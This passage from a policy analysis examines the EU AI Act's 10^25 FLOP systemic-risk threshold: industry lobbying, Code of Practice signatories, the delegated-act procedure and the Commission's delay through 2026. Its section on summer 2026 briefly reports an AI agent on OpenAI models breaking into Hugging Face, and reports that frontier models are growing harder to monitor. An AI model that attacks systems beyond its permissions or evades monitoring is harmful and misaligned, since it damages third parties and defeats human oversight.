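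Meta may have had more to gain from a delay than from a higher threshold, because a delay would have suspended every duty for every model, while a higher threshold would only have removed the systemic-risk duties from models of a certain size. Refusing the Code also required no decision from the Commission, though Meta gave up the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that signatories could expect. The US administration criticised the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), so the American companies that signed it went against their own government's view.

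### The other large developers

Google signed the Code less than two years after its non-paper argued for performance tests and against any compute threshold. Signing is consistent with those positions, because in 2023 Google had also proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models. OpenAI also signed, having accepted in 2023 that a threshold could be based on capability or on resources such as compute.

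Microsoft also signed, about six weeks after asking the German economics ministry to support raising the threshold to 10^26. Amazon signed too. It was one of the members behind the CERRE paper on technological neutrality, but the paper's criticism of compute thresholds is not a statement by Amazon.

Anthropic has said more about the general subject than about the EU threshold. Co-founder Jack Clark criticised the likely reach of the Act's 10^25 threshold in March 2024. On 12 September 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, who would have desks in the company, access close to that of its own risk staff and the freedom to publish their findings.

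Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Amodei's post doesn't mention Europe and argued that much of what he described had been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is right for risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reports. But Article 55 doesn't require a company to let outsiders work inside it, so Amodei's commitment to do this goes beyond the Act. The commitment also fits a preference for examining models directly, although he did not propose replacing the compute threshold.

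xAI's signature is the most surprising. Its Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, yet xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. A company that found the threshold's consequences the most burdensome part of the Act would probably have signed the other two chapters instead.

### Does a company's position follow its distance from the threshold?

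If companies lobbied only for what a move to 10^26 would save them, the loudest requests would come from developers just above 10^25. The size of the saving also depends on how soon a company's next models would cross the new line. If m is the estimate divided by 10^25 and the company's largest training run grows 4.6 times a year, the industry's historical rate, the relief lasts about

t = 12 × ln(10/m) / ln 4.6 months

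counted from the model in question. The table applies this to the mid-2025 estimates. It includes Nvidia, whose Nemotron-4 340B took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

| Developer | Multiple of 10^25 | Effect of a move to 10^26 | Months of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 46 | None | 0 |
| Anthropic | 15 | Probably none for its largest model | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6.4 | Presumption ends | 4 |
| Meta | 5.2 | Presumption ends | 5 |
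| Google | 5.0 | Presumption ends | 5 |
| Zhipu | 3.6 | Presumption ends | 8 |
| Mistral | 2.1 | Presumption ends | 12 |
| Nvidia | 1.8 | Presumption ends | 13 |

The figures for the largest developers are too low for mid-2025, when Microsoft asked for the change. Google's estimate is for a model from December 2023, and at this rate Google would have passed 10^26 in mid-2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta could still have benefited from a higher threshold for their smaller models, but not for their next flagships.

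Mistral's figure is probably too low, because its compute has grown more slowly than the industry's. Even if Large 4 had used the whole cluster for five months at 50% utilisation, the total would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and only just over 10^26 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore almost certainly still exempt all of Mistral's models more than two years after Large 2. No other developer in the table with a documented view of the Act stood to gain as much for as long.

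Developers' distance from the threshold only partly explains the positions taken. France asked for an urgent review, as expected of a country whose leading developer, Mistral, is just above the threshold. Mistral itself asked the EU to "define" thresholds but gave no number. Meta had a large direct interest in the threshold but attacked the Code instead. The only documented request for a 10^26 threshold came from Microsoft, which had no model above 10^25 on Epoch's list.

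Microsoft's position makes more sense given that it runs a cloud platform whose customers fine-tune models developed by other companies. Suppose a customer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25. Under the Commission's April 2025 draft, which was current when Microsoft wrote, the customer would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model because the modification used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^26, neither the original nor the modified model would have counted as a systemic-risk model, and the customer would have had only the ordinary duties.

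In July the Commission solved most of this problem without changing the threshold. Under the one-third rule, the customer would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, and it has used less than a third of that. The threshold still matters to customers who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. Their limit is a third of the threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the customer in the example would still become a provider. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would presumably raise that limit to 3.3 × 10^25, and the customer would then stay below it. Most developers don't publish their compute, so a cloud platform still has some reason to want the higher threshold.

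Distance from the threshold explains even less well which developers signed the Code. Meta, Google and OpenAI were all between 5 and 6.5 times the threshold, and only Meta refused. A company that releases its models' parameters has little control over what happens next, but this doesn't seem enough to explain Meta's refusal, since Mistral also releases parameters and signed the Code.

Of the 12 developers on Epoch's list, four signed the Code of Practice in full, xAI signed one chapter and seven are missing from the Commission's page of signatories. Five of those seven (Nvidia, Inflection, Huawei, ByteDance and the Saudi company Aramco) had no model above 2.5 × 10^25. Several of them may not offer these models in Europe, so their absence doesn't necessarily show reluctance among companies just above the line. The total of 12 is within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the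 Safety and Security chapter had assumed. In their statement, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they accepted that the 10^25 threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but warned that it might soon stop working as intended.

Trade associations make the pattern harder to see because their members want different things. A developer above the threshold gains if it is raised, a smaller competitor may prefer to keep it where it is, and a bank that buys models mainly wants to avoid becoming a provider. Bitkom asked for six-monthly reviews without proposing a figure, which could suit both members that want a higher threshold and members that want no change. AFME's members mostly buy models, so most of them would notice little difference if the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26.

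## Can the Commission change the threshold, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and has had this power since 1 August 2024. At the start of December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission had reportedly planned an update as early as July 2025.

### What Article 51(3) requires

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The word "shall" means that if the Commission concluded that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art, it would be legally required to change the threshold. But the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no deadline for that decision.

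Article 51(3) uses "shall" for changes to the threshold but sets no deadline. Other parts of the Act have looser or stricter rules. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added one of each. Under Article 30(2), the Commission "is empowered" to change a list of technical codes but does not have to. Under Article 2(13), it "shall adopt" acts on overlaps between the AI Act and product law by 2 August 2027. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year, according to its AI Act service desk, which gives no such interval for the threshold.

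In March 2025 the European Commission wrote that it "may update the threshold", but its *General FAQ*, as it stood in April 2026, said it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". The later wording is closer to the law, but it commits the Commission to little because the Commission itself decides what is necessary. Parliament, the Council or a member state could in principle sue it for failing to act, but they would have to prove that a change was necessary, and the Act doesn't specify how far the frontier can move before 10^25 stops reflecting it.

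The wording of Article 51(3) allows the European Commission to lower the threshold as well as raise it. The article uses the neutral verb "amend", and its two examples of technical change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, could support changes in opposite directions. Any change must serve the purpose the Commission described as continuing "to single out the most advanced models". Lowering the threshold would fit that purpose if developers were building the most advanced models with less than 10^25 FLOP. Lowering it to keep covering a fixed level of danger would be harder to justify. Hacker's December 2023 proposal of 10^24 FLOP would have had this problem, since he wanted it to cover GPT-3.5, which was already behind GPT-4.

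The Commission could also supplement the compute threshold with others. In March 2025 it mentioned "additional thresholds" as an option, without saying what they would measure. Article 51(3) refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no figure. The plural may be left over from the negotiations, when the draft also had a threshold for business users. It could also mean that the Commission can set a figure for the capability test in paragraph 1, such as a minimum benchmark score.

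A delegated act can amend only the non-essential parts of a law. Adding a benchmark score alongside the FLOP count has a clear basis in Article 51(3), but abolishing the FLOP count would be much easier to challenge. The Commission also couldn't use Article 51(3) to require notification at 10^25 FLOP and the full set of duties only at 10^26, because the duties come from Articles 52 and 55. Parliament and the Council would have to legislate for that. The Commission told the drafters of the Code of Practice that the Code can't change the threshold either.

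### How long a change would take

Article 97 sets out the procedure for a delegated act:

1. The Commission consults experts named by each member state. The article sets no minimum length for this. The Commission usually also opens the draft to public comment for four weeks.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object. Either of them can extend the period by another three months.
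4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

The table applies these steps to a draft that the Commission publishes on 4 January 2027 and adopts as soon as the comment period ends.

| What Parliament and the Council do | Adoption and notification | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both say early that they won't object | 1 February 2027 | February or March 2027 |
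| Neither objects within three months | 1 February 2027 | Early May 2027 |
| One of them takes three more months, and neither objects | 1 February 2027 | Early August 2027 |

The law therefore sets no real minimum time, but a realistic minimum is about four months after a draft is published, and seven months is quite possible. Writing the draft takes additional time.

Some of the requests in 2025 allowed too little time for this. France's document of 20 January asked for a new threshold before 2 August, so the Commission would have had to adopt the act by 2 May to give Parliament and the Council the normal three months to object. Microsoft wrote on 23 June that it ideally wanted the change by 2 August, 40 days later. That would have been possible only if Parliament and the Council had both agreed at once not to object.

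The frontier also moves during the procedure. If the largest training runs grow 4.6 times a year, they grow by a factor of

4.6^(4/12) ≈ 1.7

in four months and about 2.4 in seven. A threshold that matched the frontier on the day of the draft would already be behind it when it took effect, so the Commission would have to aim ahead, as the Spanish presidency did in October 2023.

Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but can't rewrite it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments, so France and Germany couldn't block a lower threshold on their own. Either institution can at any time revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts, but that wouldn't undo an act already in force.

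The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report to them on the delegation as a whole nine months before the end, or by about the start of November 2028. The power comes with no other dated duty.

### From DeepSeek to the note of February 2026

The release of DeepSeek's models around the turn of 2025 led to discussions inside the Commission about changing the threshold, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, published that spring. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm's news service that developers had probably trained many models above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown they could also reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

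A single compute threshold can't solve both problems, because raising it would leave DeepSeek even further outside and lowering it would bring more models into scope. Regnier said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks and indicators of capability. He gave no figure or date, but pointed out that the AI Office could designate models by their capabilities in the meantime. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating an app as widely used as DeepSeek's, whatever its compute. No such designation has become public.

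Bertuzzi reported that by 30 July 2025 the Commission had a plan to update the threshold. It intended to tell member states' representatives about the plan at the AI Board on 18 September, and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

That separation had practical advantages for the Commission. A delegated act can take effect in about four months, whereas the simplification law took about eight from the Commission's proposal in November 2025. Parliament and the Council could also have chosen their own figure in an ordinary law, but they can only accept or reject the one the Commission sets in a delegated act.

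Speed was an advantage only if the Commission acted, and no draft act followed. It is not publicly known whether the September briefing took place or what governments said there. At the historical growth rate, the largest training run would have grown almost eightfold in the 16 months from the end of July 2025 to the end of November 2026.

MLex saw an internal Commission note from February 2026, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises MLex's account. The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year. Its top priority was a measure on how it would enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including procedural safeguards and fines. It put the criteria for systemic risk on a separate list of "de-prioritised" items, and it was unclear whether this meant they would not come in 2026.

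A review is a weaker commitment than a plan to update, because the Commission can review the threshold and keep it. The Commission's decision to set the criteria aside matters more. If those criteria include the benchmarks that Regnier mentioned, the Commission chose to consider the compute threshold first and capability later. It could then address the many models above the threshold, but not capable models below it unless it designated them one by one.

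Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi called this an early test of whether the people applying the Act could keep up with the market, and how far they could adapt the rules without making them unpredictable for companies.

### The amending law left the threshold alone

Lawmakers had a chance to change the threshold themselves through the Digital Omnibus. The Council had its negotiating position by 13 March 2026 (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board Meeting*). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the law is dated 8 July (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

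Its 43 points amending the AI Act skip from Article 50, on transparency, to Article 56, on codes of practice, leaving Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. In the opening recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the changes mainly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. These problems concern high-risk AI systems much more than large models.

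The law does address the Commission's power over the threshold in one place. Lawmakers had to rewrite parts of Article 97 to add the two new delegations, and they kept Article 51(3) on the list of delegated powers with the same five-year term and objection periods. They therefore had a chance to change this power in 2026 and left it with the Commission. The final text doesn't show whether any government or member of Parliament proposed a different number during the negotiations, so it is weak evidence that nobody wanted one.

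### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission's enforcement powers began days later, on 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained of Europe's silence. A Commission official said the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil society groups urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to use the new powers with confidence.

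Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Commission can focus on these providers without a new threshold, because it chooses whom to investigate.

Uuk reported that the Commission made its first requests for information in August and by November had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

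The debate has therefore moved towards enforcement. In their November open letter, the non-profit groups called for checks on declared compute and full use of the Commission's powers. According to Uuk's summary, they did not ask for a different threshold. That month, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which is the kind of evidence a review of the threshold would need. The reported agenda for the AI Board's meeting two days later, on 18 November, also included a technological stocktaking but no item on the threshold.

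The 10^25 threshold appears to cover the companies involved in the incidents, since Epoch AI estimates that large models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were above it in 2025. The incidents are therefore not evidence that it is too high. The effect of raising it to 10^26 is less clear, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's models might lose the presumption of systemic risk, which makes an increase harder to defend politically than it was in 2025.

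### Reasons to act and reasons to wait

Predictability is a good reason not to lower the threshold at short notice. A developer can plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay outside the systemic-risk rules. If the threshold later falls to 5 × 10^24, the developer can't undo the training and would have to take on duties it hadn't planned for. The Commission could reduce this problem by giving developers more time to comply for models they have already trained.

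The argument is much weaker against a higher threshold, because raising it would mostly release companies from duties. They might regret money already spent on compliance, but few would object to the change. The delay has also made planning harder. A company that started a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in autumn 2025, after hearing of a planned update, could not know whether the systemic-risk duties would still apply to the model at release.

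The Commission's evidence also makes a rise easier to assess than a cut. Since August 2025 providers have had to send it a compute estimate for every new model above 10^25, so it should know better than any outsider which models would fall below a higher threshold. It has no comparable information about models already below the threshold, and would have to ask for their documentation or test them itself to assess a cut.

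Capability tests could fill that gap, but the Commission has set aside its work on the criteria, and Europe also lacks agreed standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025, since updated), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

The Commission faces political pressure from several directions. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, cited the extra rules for general-purpose models as an example of regulation that holds back innovation in a 2024 report for the Commission, as Pinsent Masons noted. Von der Leyen then promised to "cut red tape" around AI. The American government has attacked the EU's digital rules more broadly, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine of €890 million against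 Google under another law. A higher threshold would please critics of regulation, but it would also look like a concession to Washington at a time when civil society groups are asking the Commission to be firmer.

Staff workload is probably the best practical argument for raising the threshold. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. Kumar and Manning's median projection of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 would mean about two models per person, though not every model is on the EU market. The Omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but only within the normal budget procedure.

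However, changing the threshold now would complicate enforcement that has just begun. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can demand information to check that a provider complies with Articles 53 and 55. Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models, so if the threshold rose to 10^26 during an inquiry, the provider of a model at 4 × 10^25 could argue that the safety questions no longer applied to it. Earlier breaches would presumably still count, but the Commission would have less reason to pursue them.

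The case for waiting gets weaker in 2027, because providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most of the models that Epoch AI placed between 10^25 and 10^26 are in this group, including Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. If the threshold rose to 10^26 before the deadline, their providers would never have to meet the systemic-risk duties for these models unless the Commission designated them. If it rose later, they would already have had to comply. To be sure the change took effect in time, the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by 2 February 2027, or by 2 May if neither Parliament nor the Council asked for an extension.
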